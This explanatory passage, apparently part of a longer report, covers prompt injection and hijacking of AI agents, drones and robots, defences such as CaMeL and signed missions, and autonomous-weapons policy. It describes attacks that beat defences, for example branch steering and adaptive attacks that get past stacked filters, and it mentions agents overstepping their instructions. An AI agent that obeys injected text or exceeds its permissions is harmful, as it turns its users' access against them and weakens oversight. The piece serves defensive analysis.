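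This progress is consistent with the results for the 12 defences, because the benchmark replays 1,804 attacks that had worked on other models, and nobody had adapted them to Fable 5.1. Anthropic notes that models usually do worse when contestants have attacked them directly, and it leaves such models out of the comparison.

The scores also depend on how new the attacks are. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* gave 15-try attack success rates of 2.0 percent for Opus 5 and 2.8 percent for Fable 5. Both rates more than doubled in Anthropic's September figures, which cover nine more scenarios and 670 more attacks. The added attacks are the most likely reason, though Anthropic also changed how some requests were handled during testing.

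Agents that work from a screen remain the easiest to hijack. After 15 tries, attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded 4.1 percent of the time when it operated a computer through its screen, 0.3 percent when it wrote software and never when it used other tools. VentureBeat reported that 200 attempts to hijack Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, all failed on a coding task. When the model worked from a screen, the attacker's chance of success reached 78.6 percent by the 200th attempt, or 57.1 percent with extra safeguards.

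Anthropic adds two layers to some products, one that scans incoming text for hidden instructions and one that blocks dangerous actions. In a test of Opus 5 as a browser agent, attacks had a 3.7 percent success rate against the model alone and did not succeed in any of 129 scenarios when both layers were added. Even if attacks could succeed in 2.3 percent of all such scenarios, a test of 129 would find no successes about one time in 20. If each layer independently missed 10 percent of attacks, the two together would miss 1 percent. But an adaptive attacker looks for attacks that pass both, and Nasr and colleagues found that stacking filters did not stop their attacks.

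### CaMeL: fixing the plan first

Google DeepMind's CaMeL, published in 2025, restricts what a fooled model can affect rather than trying to make a model impossible to fool. The design builds on software developer Simon Willison's earlier idea of separating two models, and he explains it in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025).

Suppose Maya asks her AI assistant to send Bob the document he requested at their last meeting. His address and the document's name are in her meeting notes, which an attacker has edited.

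1. A planning model receives Maya's request but not the notes. It writes a short program that opens the notes, extracts the address and the document's name, fetches the document and emails it. The plan is now fixed.
2. Ordinary software runs this program one step at a time and opens the notes. The planning model never sees them.
3. A second model, which cannot use any tools, reads the notes and returns the address and the document's name. If the notes contain an order to delete Maya's files, this model cannot carry it out, and no step in the plan deletes anything.
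4. The software tags each piece of data with where it came from and who may read it. The address gets a tag showing that it came from the notes.
5. Before sending the email, the software checks a rule that allows only trusted recipients. If the address is not on Maya's list, the software asks Maya.

The tags are necessary because the attacker's text could make the second model return the attacker's address instead of Bob's. The plan would then run exactly as written and send the document to the attacker. Data made from other data inherits their limits. If z is calculated from x and y, then

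sources(z) = sources(x) ∪ sources(y)

readers(z) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

For example, if a summary draws on a public brochure and a confidential salary list, only people who may read the salary list may read the summary.

CaMeL guarantees that nothing in the notes can add a step to the plan or change its logic. This holds against adaptive attackers, because no model that can choose actions reads their text. But the guarantee depends on the software being correct and on Maya having set sensible rules. The attacker could still name a different document that Bob is allowed to read, and the assistant would send him the wrong one.

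Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, list further gaps in CaMeL. It treats the user's request as safe, although someone may have tricked the user into pasting it. It does not check its final answer, so a summary may repeat a harmful instruction to a person who then follows it. It can also leak information indirectly. If a program visits a website once for every name on a secret list, the site's owner can count the visits and learn how long the list is. Tallam and Miller recommend a machine-checked proof that the software enforcing the rules is correct, like the proof for the seL4 kernel.

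Security measures also reduce the useful work an agent completes. Tallam and Miller report that CaMeL completed 67 percent of the tasks in the AgentDojo test set. *AgentSys* (2026), which proposes a competing defence, ran CaMeL with the small model GPT-4o-mini. No attack succeeded, but the agent completed only 30 percent of its ordinary tasks. The planning model has to plan every step in advance without seeing the data, so the model's ability probably explains much of the difference between the two completion rates.

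An agent cannot plan some tasks in advance. If Maya asks her assistant to do whatever her landlord's latest email requires, the assistant has to read the email to learn the steps. Such requests are also the most dangerous for an undefended agent. In AutoDojo's simulated bank, attacks on Gemini 2.5 Flash without defences worked 66.7 percent of the time when the user had left the action open and 13.9 percent of the time when the user had specified everything.

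Asking the user to approve doubtful actions can recover some of the lost tasks, but Willison warns that people who see many requests start to approve them without reading. Tallam and Miller suggest allowing harmless actions, asking for quick confirmation of moderately risky ones and requiring stronger approval for irreversible ones, such as bank transfers.

When an agent keeps memory between tasks, an attacker's text can enter during one task and take effect during a later one. *SPA* (2026) extends CaMeL's approach by keeping the tags on stored data, so the limits still apply when the agent uses the data again.

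### Private data, untrusted text and outside action

A simpler rule is that an agent should not combine access to private data, exposure to untrusted text and the power to act on the outside world. Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for a closely related combination, in which the third element is the power to communicate externally. *Prompt injection* (Willison, 2025) reports a version for developers, the Agents Rule of Two, which appeared in late 2025. It allows an agent any two of the three and requires human approval if it needs all of them.

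If Maya's assistant reads her mail but cannot send anything, an attacker who injects instructions may mislead her but cannot make it forward her messages. If it can browse the web and post online but cannot open her files, it cannot leak what is in them. If it handles her files and sends mail but reads only text she wrote, the attacker cannot get instructions to it.

Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, describes a paper by 11 researchers that recommends similar restrictions. The paper's designs deliberately prevent agents from solving arbitrary tasks, so they suit an assistant with one job better than a general-purpose one.

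The rule is less useful for drones and robots because it mainly prevents data theft, and a drone can do harm with only a camera and motors. An attacker who controls what the camera sees may be able to steer the drone without access to any private data. Removing the camera or the motors would defeat the drone's purpose, so its designers have to limit which actions it may take.

### Plans for agents that must look

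CaMeL works well with email because the planning model can guess what an email will look like, but a machine that acts on what it sees may encounter almost anything. The closest test so far is *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026), which used agents that operate a computer by looking at its screen. The planning model wrote a plan with many branches before any model looked at the screen. For example, one branch might close a cookie notice, and another might go straight to the search box if there is no notice. A second model then looks at the screen and answers the plan's questions, and ordinary software follows the matching branch.

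These plans averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with about 5 and 4 for AgentDojo's tasks. Without these restrictions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had completed 109 of the automatically checked tasks. With them, it completed 62 of those (57 percent) within five attempts and 31 (28 percent) on the first. The first-attempt figure better describes what a user would get, because the five-attempt figure applies only if someone can pick out the successful try.

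An attacker could no longer add actions, but could still mislead the model that interpreted the screen. The researchers call this branch steering. In one attack, an advert imitated a cookie notice, so the agent clicked on it and went to the attacker's website. Foerster and colleagues tried checking the screen against the page's underlying code and asking a second model to confirm the first one's interpretation, but their attacks got past both checks.

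A fixed plan would guarantee that a drone takes only actions on a set list, but what its camera sees would still determine which of them it takes. A roadside sign could not add a new destination, but the sign in the CHAI landing experiment would still work, because choosing between two roofs is part of the plan and the sign only affects which one looks safe. The umbrella that draws in camera drones would also still work, because the owner asked the drone to follow the person in the box.

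### Robots that need a signed mission

In the hospital example described earlier, a printed notice redirects a robot carrying medicine to the wrong nurses' station. Chepuri and Srivastava propose a check, AuthGuard-R, that does not rely on the robot's AI model. The operator digitally signs a mission that names the robot, the package, the destination, the permitted areas and the time limit. The AI model may propose any action a, but the robot carries it out only if

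a ∈ Π(s, t) and S(s, a) = 1

Π(s, t) is the set of actions that the mission permits in situation s at time t, and S is a separate check for physical danger. Each piece of information also has a label for its source. The robot can use text that its camera reads as information, but only an operator or supervisor can change the destination.

In Chepuri and Srivastava's trials, the two models followed an injected change 109 times, and AuthGuard-R rejected all 109 resulting actions. This is not very surprising, because the check applies fixed rules and every one of those actions broke them. The result shows that the rules worked as intended on written plans. Chepuri and Srivastava call the evaluation preliminary and have not yet tested the system in a simulator or on a moving robot. Even if the notice is genuine, the medicine stays undelivered until someone signs a new mission.

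The check is outside the model, so it can also catch harmful actions with other causes. Gong and colleagues describe how a backdoor in a robot's model, or a compromised cloud service that feeds it false information, can cause dangerous movements. AuthGuard-R could stop those movements if they broke the mission's limits.

The system cannot correct a robot's mistaken idea of where it is or what it is holding. Chepuri and Srivastava acknowledge that it can fail if the robot confuses two rooms. A drone permitted to strike only inside a certain area has the same weakness, because a false satellite signal could make it calculate that it was inside, and the signed mission would then permit a strike in the wrong place. A mission that simply permits attacks on enemy vehicles would also offer little protection against a pattern that makes a friendly truck look like one.

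### Military tests of AI under attack

DARPA's SABER programme (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness) aims to build a red team that can test AI-enabled battlefield systems by attacking them in realistic conditions. An earlier DARPA programme, GARD, developed defences against adversarial examples and public tools for testing those defences.

SABER is meant to combine attacks on AI with physical, cyber and electronic attacks, whereas the laboratory tests above mostly try one method at a time. A drone that refers suspicious signs to its operator is well protected until jamming cuts the link, and then it must either give up the mission or decide without the operator.

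Results for individual weapons will probably stay secret, as the weapons' names did in GAO's review. A summary would be useful to outsiders only if it included whether the red team could adapt its attacks to each defence and how many ordinary missions the protected system still completed.

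## What delegating decisions to AI does to the risk

Armies want weapons that need no operator during an attack mainly because of jamming. Supporters of such weapons also point out that nobody can take over a drone through a radio link it does not have. But delegating decisions to AI changes which other parts an opponent can attack and how much damage a successful attack does.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) uses a formula that is common in national security:

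risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence

Risk can be calculated as threat times vulnerability times consequence. Threat covers the people who might attack and their abilities, vulnerability covers the weaknesses they can exploit, and consequence is the harm that follows. If a change halves vulnerability but triples consequence, the risk grows by 50 percent. Removing a drone's communications link removes one vulnerability, but whether this lowers the risk also depends on how threat and consequence change.

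### What a missing radio link protects

An opponent can jam a drone's radio link, or use it to send the drone false commands, watch its video or find its operator. Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine* points out that a drone flying without a control link has no link to jam and does not reveal its operator's location.

An invented example shows how much this might be worth. Suppose an opponent can try to hijack a drone by three independent routes. The radio link offers a 5 percent chance of success, the camera 2 percent, and the stored data or a supplier 1 percent. The chance that at least one route works is

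1 − (0.95 × 0.98 × 0.99) ≈ 7.8 percent

Without the radio link, the total risk falls to 3.0 percent. But a drone that selects its own target relies more heavily on its camera. If this raises the camera's contribution from 2 to 8 percent, the total becomes 8.9 percent, which is higher than with the radio link. The two designs are equally risky when the camera contributes about 7 percent. Nobody has published real figures of this kind for a weapon, so the security argument for removing the link rests on an untested assumption that the camera is harder to exploit than the radio.

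Owners can also stop false commands while keeping a human pilot, by authenticating the link or replacing it with a fibre-optic cable. Authentication cannot stop jamming, so autonomy helps most against that. But jamming rarely lets an attacker take control of a drone, so autonomy mainly protects against the less serious results of an attack.

The owner also loses the ability to call the drone back. A designer could keep a receiver that accepts only an authenticated order to abort. An attacker who forged that order could end the mission but not redirect it. Jamming could still block the owner's order.

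### The Zaporizhzhia strike

On 6 July 2026 a small fixed-wing Russian drone, a Molniya, flew into the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia with about five others. Its operators had launched it towards a petrol station 14 kilometres from the front line and had no radio link to it, according to a Hindustan Times summary of a New York Times investigation. As the drone approached, its software selected something to hit, most likely the propane tanks it had been trained to recognise. The drone instead struck the wall of an apartment building and exploded near people sheltering there, killing Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men, Oleksiy Svirin and Roman Karpiy.

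Meduza's *NYT* (2026) lists the evidence that no person was in control. Ukrainian investigators found cameras in the drones but no antennas for reaching an operator, and none of the drones in the group was transmitting. Inside, they found a Jetson Orin, a small computer made by the American company Nvidia. It was not encrypted, so they could view the terrain images the drone used for navigation and examine code that, they said, showed the kinds of target it had been trained to attack.

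These findings come from one side in the war, but Nvidia confirmed that the modules in the newspaper's photographs were Jetson Orins, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*. Those modules came from two other drones, and Meduza notes that the article does not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people. The evidence that Russia flew such drones without operators is therefore stronger than the evidence of what this drone's software selected.

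People can also disagree about who chose the target. An operator picked the petrol station, so one could describe the propane tanks as an aiming point on a human-chosen target, much like last-mile autonomy. However, pilots of earlier AI-guided drones had to confirm the target in real time, according to Antena 3's *Minicomputere fabricate de Nvidia alimentează dronele cu inteligență artificială ale Moscovei*. In this attack nobody saw the camera's view, and the software had learned to recognise a range of targets. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS told the New York Times that the attack was the first documented case of civilian deaths caused by a Russian drone with fully autonomous targeting.

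Nobody hijacked the Russian drone, and its design protected it from jamming as intended because it had no control link for Ukrainian jammers to cut. Without that link, nobody could steer it away from the apartment building. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* reports that the drone failed to manoeuvre around the building, so the deaths may have had more to do with how it flew than with which target it selected. A pilot with a working video link might have avoided the building, or might have hit the petrol station and killed other people.

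### What an opponent can still reach

A drone like this still has a camera, a trained model, stored data and suppliers.

Defenders in Zaporizhzhia have already tried to exploit the drones' cameras by propping plastic sheeting at odd angles around propane tanks to confuse the image recognition, according to Tom's Hardware. The sheeting is meant to make the software miss a target, so it would mislead the drone without giving anyone control over where the drone goes. The reports do not say whether it has worked. A pattern like the one on the umbrella that drew in camera drones might work against software that only recognises objects, but a sign with written orders would not.

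Reading the stored model could help an opponent design such a pattern, because the umbrella patterns worked best on the models they were designed for. The terrain images also reveal the planned route, including the places where a drone has few landmarks to check its position against. None of the accounts reports that Ukraine has used the recovered data in this way.

Encrypting the module would make this harder but not impossible, because a drone without a link has to carry everything it needs to decrypt its own data. Encryption would also make evidence harder for investigators to read. Hindustan Times notes that a drone with last-mile autonomy and one that selects its own target can have the same airframe, camera and computer, and differ only in software. Enforcing an agreement that allowed one and banned the other would therefore depend on what investigators could read from wreckage.

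The supply chain is also vulnerable. Nvidia says it does not sell these modules in Russia and cannot track them after resale. Ukrainian authorities estimate that about 60 percent of the foreign components in Russian weapons arrive through China, according to The Insider. An army that buys through middlemen cannot easily tell whether someone has altered a part on the way. A hostile supplier can exploit this, as when Hezbollah was sold pagers with explosives hidden inside. There is no sign that anyone has tampered with the modules in Russian drones.

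Ukrainian investigators have linked the Jetson Orin module to four families of Russian weapons, including an upgraded Shahed drone and a cruise missile. All four might therefore share any flaw in the module. An attacker would still need a way to reach the flaw, and the weapons probably do not all run the same targeting software.

### One flaw in a thousand drones

In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016), Paul Scharre, who led the Pentagon group that drafted its first directive on autonomous weapons, argued that the danger depends on how much damage a weapon can do before a person can intervene, as well as on how often it fails. A person who approves each attack can notice that something is wrong and stop. An autonomous weapon with a fault may keep attacking the wrong targets until it runs out of ammunition, and every other weapon with the same fault may do so at the same time.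 An enemy could trigger the fault deliberately.

Average losses hide the danger of a shared weakness. If each drone in a fleet of 1,000 has an independent 1 percent chance of failing, the fleet loses 10 drones on average. The average is the same if there is instead a 1 percent chance that an enemy finds and uses a weakness that all the drones share, but in that case the whole fleet fails together.

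| | Independent failures | One shared weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Average number lost | 10 | 10 |
| Typical spread around the average (standard deviation) | 3 | 99 |
| Chance of losing none | 0.004% | 99% |
| Chance of losing more than 25 | under 0.01% | 1% |
| Chance of losing all 1,000 | practically zero | 1% |

A commander can plan for independent failures by sending a few extra drones, but this doesn't help against a shared weakness because the extra drones have it too. If the weakness allows hijacking, the enemy might also gain 1,000 drones. The enemy can wait to exploit the weakness until the battle in which it will do the most harm.

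Real fleets fall between these extremes. If p is each drone's chance of failing, n the number of drones and r the correlation between any two failures, the variance of the number lost is

n·p·(1 − p)·[1 + (n − 1)·r]

With no correlation (r = 0), the standard deviation is about 3. A correlation of only 0.01 raises it to about 10, so a small amount of shared weakness makes outcomes much more variable in a large fleet.

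Shared weaknesses existed long before AI, as the sixteen DJI models with one flaw and the thousands of disabled KA-SAT modems show. When the same AI model makes decisions for many drones, they also share its judgement. A thousand copies of that model may all mistake the same painted pattern for a tank, whereas a thousand human pilots would not all do so, even if they used the same vulnerable radio.

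Using different software in different drones reduces the risk of losing the whole fleet at once. Suppose any one program has an independent 1 percent chance of a fatal weakness. Splitting the fleet evenly between two programs raises the chance of losing at least half of it from 1 percent to about 2 percent, but cuts the chance of losing all of it from 1 percent to 1 in 10,000. The US Air Force may gain some of this benefit with its planned uncrewed jets. Hindustan Times reports that one of them, the YFQ-44A, has switched in flight between autonomy software from two companies. The ability to change software also makes the channel that loads it a target.

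Different makers do not guarantee different weaknesses, however. In the public contest on hijacking AI agents, one family of attacks worked on nine models. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, explains why with a model from software engineering. Let b(x) be the chance that one system makes an error in situation x, and t(x) the chance that a second system, meant to check it, misses the error. The share of errors that get past both is

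average of b × average of t + Cov(b, t)

The last term, the covariance, is positive when both systems find the same situations difficult. Suppose that in 90 percent of scenes a drone's model errs 1 percent of the time and a checking model misses 1 percent of those errors. In the other 10 percent, perhaps because of snow or smoke, both rates are 50 percent. Each rate then averages 5.9 percent. If the two systems were independent, an error would get past both in only 0.35 percent of scenes, but it actually does so in 2.5 percent, about seven times as many. An enemy who can create the difficult scenes gains even more, because an error gets past both systems in 25 percent of them.

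Ghanem hypothesizes that in software security, where one family of models may write, defend and test code, all three roles fail together. Older research gives this hypothesis a solid basis. In a 1986 experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, 27 independently written programs for the same task failed on the same inputs far more often than expected by chance. Ghanem concludes that a different kind of check, such as formal verification or a fixed rule, can restore independence for the errors it covers. The signed mission that AuthGuard-R requires is a check of this kind.

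### Three hundred actions in half an hour

Speed is another reason that a hijacked machine may do more harm. If a system takes r actions a minute and its owner needs t minutes to stop it, the number of harmful actions is

N = r × t

A hijacked system that acts 10 times a minute takes 300 actions in half an hour. If each action requires a person, who acts once every 3 minutes, only 10 happen in that time, even if the attacker deceives the person every time.

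The formula also shows that early detection can limit the harm, even when the machine is fast. If the owner notices after one minute and can cut the system off, the fast machine also takes only 10 actions. A ceiling on the number of actions works even if nobody notices. The risk therefore depends on whether the attacker can hide, as most successful attacks in the hijacking contest had to.

A one-way attack drone can explode only once, so faster decisions add little to the damage it can do. The danger from the Molniya, one such drone, comes from how many there are. Decision speed matters more for an air-defence battery with many missiles, for software that assigns targets to other weapons, and for an AI agent with access to a company's accounts.

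Bruce Schneier, a security specialist, and Barath Raghavan, a computer scientist, make a related argument about agents in *Agentic AI's OODA Loop Problem* (2025). The title refers to US Air Force colonel John Boyd's description of combat as a cycle in which a pilot observes, orients, decides and acts, and whoever completes the cycle faster has the advantage. Boyd's pilots could mostly trust their own instruments, but an AI agent observes the world through web pages, emails and other material that an opponent may have written. If an opponent did write it, a faster agent only carries out the opponent's wishes sooner. Schneier and Raghavan conclude that developers can make an agent any two of fast, smart and secure, but not all three. A smart agent that checks everything is slow, and a fast agent that is secure can do only narrow tasks.

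Trials of defences partly support the view that AI agents face a trade-off between speed, ability and security, because the CaMeL defence makes agents safer but less useful. However, newer models such as Claude Fable 5.1 are both more capable than their predecessors and harder to hijack with known attacks, so this trade-off may become less severe.

### Replies from defenders of military autonomy

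Supporters of autonomous weapons reply first that people also make mistakes, sometimes when the machine is right. In 1988 the crew of the American warship Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. The crew thought it was a descending fighter, although the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly recorded that it was climbing. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has long argued that a machine could follow the laws of war better than frightened or angry soldiers, partly because it does not need to protect its own life. Russia's delegate similarly said at a September meeting to prepare for the Geneva talks that autonomous weapons have large advantages under humanitarian law, according to a transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

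The philosopher Erich Riesen made a moral case in 2022 for weapons that can reliably obey the laws of war. In *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous*, Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues (2025) object that this leaves open whose laws the weapons would obey and how anyone would check their reliability. The second objection is especially serious where an enemy could hijack the weapon. A weapon that identifies tanks correctly in 99 percent of ordinary scenes may still fail in every scene an enemy has prepared, just as AI defences that stopped nearly all fixed attacks failed against attacks that adapted to them.

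Another argument for delegating is that human approval can be too slow. If 20 missiles arrive within a minute and a crew needs 10 seconds to approve each interception, the crew can approve only six. Refusing to delegate would then cause more deaths than an occasional malfunction. The argument is strong for missile defence, where the targets look unlike anything civilian and the battery stays in one place. It is weaker for a drone looking for vehicles or fuel tanks in a city, where a few seconds' delay matters much less to the attacker.

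Removing the crew reduces one risk, because an opponent can no longer deceive the operators during the flight. But people still have to load the maps, choose the search area and install updates, and an attacker who deceives one of them before launch may affect the whole fleet.

Designers can limit the damage without keeping a person in control, which is perhaps the best answer to Scharre. They can restrict how long a weapon searches, how many targets it may attack and where it may fly. *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (Amir, 2026) reports that a Swedish drone that selected and struck its own target relied on a map drawn by people. An enemy cannot easily falsify a timer or a count of shots, because neither needs an outside signal. A geographical limit is more vulnerable because it depends on the weapon's estimate of its own position, which spoofing can change.

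### Do people catch a machine's errors?

Scharre's argument assumes that a person who approves each attack will notice when the machine is wrong. But people tend to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, which psychologists call automation bias.

*Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, measured how a computer aid affects people's decisions. Students did simulated flight tasks, and some had the help of a computer aid that was usually right. The gauges were always correct, so anyone who checked them could catch the aid's mistakes. When the aid failed to point out an event, its users responded correctly 59 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent for students who had no aid. When the aid recommended something that the gauges contradicted, its users followed it about 65 percent of the time.

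The students were not trained pilots and no lives were at stake, but the military has had the same problem. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. A review by the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found that the Patriot's operation was largely automatic and that its crews had been trained to trust the software. In each case, a person at the battery could in principle have prevented the attack.

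Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn studied who is most likely to over-rely on AI in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024). They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. Some participants then received a suggestion from an AI system and others from a human analyst, and they could change their answer. People with the least experience of AI were slightly reluctant to follow it. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among those who knew the most.

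This pattern matters for armies because a short course on a new system might move recruits from suspicion to overconfidence. The experiment doesn't show that training has this effect, because it only compared people who already differed in their knowledge. Its participants were also members of the public looking at pictures, with plenty of time and no enemy trying to mislead the AI.

Ghanem's formula also applies to the human checker. A person who sees the AI's answer before forming an opinion is no longer independent of it, so the covariance rises. If people let through about 65 percent of wrong recommendations, as the students did, requiring their approval prevents only about a third of the harm. Having the person judge the picture before seeing the AI's answer would restore some independence but would take longer.

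### How readily users approve an agent's requests

When an AI agent asks for permission to run a program or change a file, its owner has to decide whether to approve the request. Anthropic reported in *Claude Code Auto Mode* (2026) that users of its coding agent approved 93 percent of such requests.

An approval rate of 93 percent does not show how often people approve something harmful. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests and 10 are the work of an attacker. A perfect checker would approve 990, or 99 percent. A user who paid no attention and refused 7 percent at random would approve 930, including about nine of the attacker's ten. A careful user who refused all ten, along with 60 harmless requests, would also approve 930. To tell these two users apart, researchers would have to plant harmful requests and count how often people refuse them.

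Anthropic's *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice* (2026) found that new users let the coding agent approve all its own actions in about 20 percent of sessions, while experienced users did so in more than 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent. This suggests that as people gain experience, they move from approving each action to watching and stepping in. That may be better than approving requests without reading them, but it only helps against a hijacking the user can see. The figures also come from a company that benefits when people trust its agents.

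Anthropic's alternative is to have a second AI model block dangerous actions. In the company's own test, this model missed 17 percent of a small set of real cases in which an agent had overstepped its instructions. A tired user would probably miss more. However, the same text may mislead both models, especially if they come from the same family.

### What the Pentagon's directive requires

The US directive on autonomy in weapons, DoDD 3000.09, treats hacking as one way a weapon can fail. Its definition of failure in the 2023 version includes enemy cyberattack, infiltration of the supply chain, jamming, spoofing and decoys, alongside human error and software faults. Several requirements follow from that:

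- Testers must check that a weapon works as expected against opponents who adapt and use realistic countermeasures.
- The weapon must be robust enough to minimise both the probability and the consequences of failures that could lead to unintended attacks.
- Its hardware and software must have protection against tampering and cyberattack that is appropriate to the harm an intruder could cause.
- Developers must test it again after significant changes.

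These rules cover most of the routes described above, and the words "probability and consequences" match Scharre's concern. They set no numerical limit and do not specify how many weapons may share one model. Their effect depends on testing, and the Pentagon's test office has lost staff. Senior officials normally have to review a fully autonomous weapon before development and again before fielding, but the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the review when the military need is urgent. In June the White House ordered an update, which was due in early September and may change any of this.

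### What the Geneva talks have agreed

The international talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 member states and decides by consensus. In 2019 its members endorsed eleven guiding principles on autonomous weapons. Under one of them, states that develop or acquire such weapons should consider physical security and safeguards against hacking and data spoofing. The principle is not binding, and it only calls on states to consider these protections.

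Later drafts dropped the explicit reference. The working text of December 2025, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), comes from the convention's group of government experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems. It does not mention hacking, spoofing or cybersecurity. Some of its measures would still limit the damage from a hijacked weapon:

- States should restrict the types of targets, the duration, the area and the number of attacks a weapon can carry out by itself.
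- The weapon should not be able to change its mission significantly without a person, including by learning during use.
- People should be able to deactivate it in time, or it should have a mechanism that destroys or disables it.
- States should test it in realistic simulations and take steps against automation bias.

The choice between deactivation and self-destruction matters for weapons without a link. Nobody could have switched off the Zaporizhzhia drone in flight, but a timer might have satisfied the draft. A deactivation command also needs authentication so that an opponent cannot use it, but the draft does not require this.

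By August 2026 the text had become stricter on some points. The International Committee of the Red Cross's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) describes provisions calling for a weapon's functions to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable, and for testing to include realistic and variable environments. These provisions might have covered hijacking indirectly, since a weapon that an enemy can mislead at will is hardly predictable.

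The experts adopted a final text by consensus on 4 September. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that the text no longer refers to predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability, after Russia, the United States and others insisted on changes. References to design and development also disappeared, which is a loss for security in particular because developers have to build in protection against tampering and spoofing before anyone uses the weapon. Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* reports that the text is not binding and that the United States sought flexibility on human judgement.

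The September text contains a broad agreed description of a lethal autonomous weapon. It covers a combination of weapons and technological components "operating together" that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator's intervention. In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), the lawyer Aurel Sari argues that this could include sensors and analysis software in a wider network, even if they only sometimes contribute to an attack. States might then have to review these components under the rules for new weapons. Sari sees this as a source of legal uncertainty, but it could help security, because an opponent who cannot reach a weapon may still be able to falsify data from a sensor that feeds it.

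The full membership met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November to decide what to do with the text. Before the meeting, the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, called for a ban on systems that people cannot adequately understand, predict or control, according to *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026). About 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*.

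The meeting ended early on 21 November with a compromise. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the government experts now have two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Until then, the November decision adds no duty to protect autonomous weapons from hijacking. Russia told the September meeting that it saw no convincing case for new restrictions and that each state should decide how people control these weapons. Any rule on hacking will therefore probably have to be one that states can check for themselves. The 2019 principle is a starting point because every member, including Russia and the United States, has already accepted its wording.
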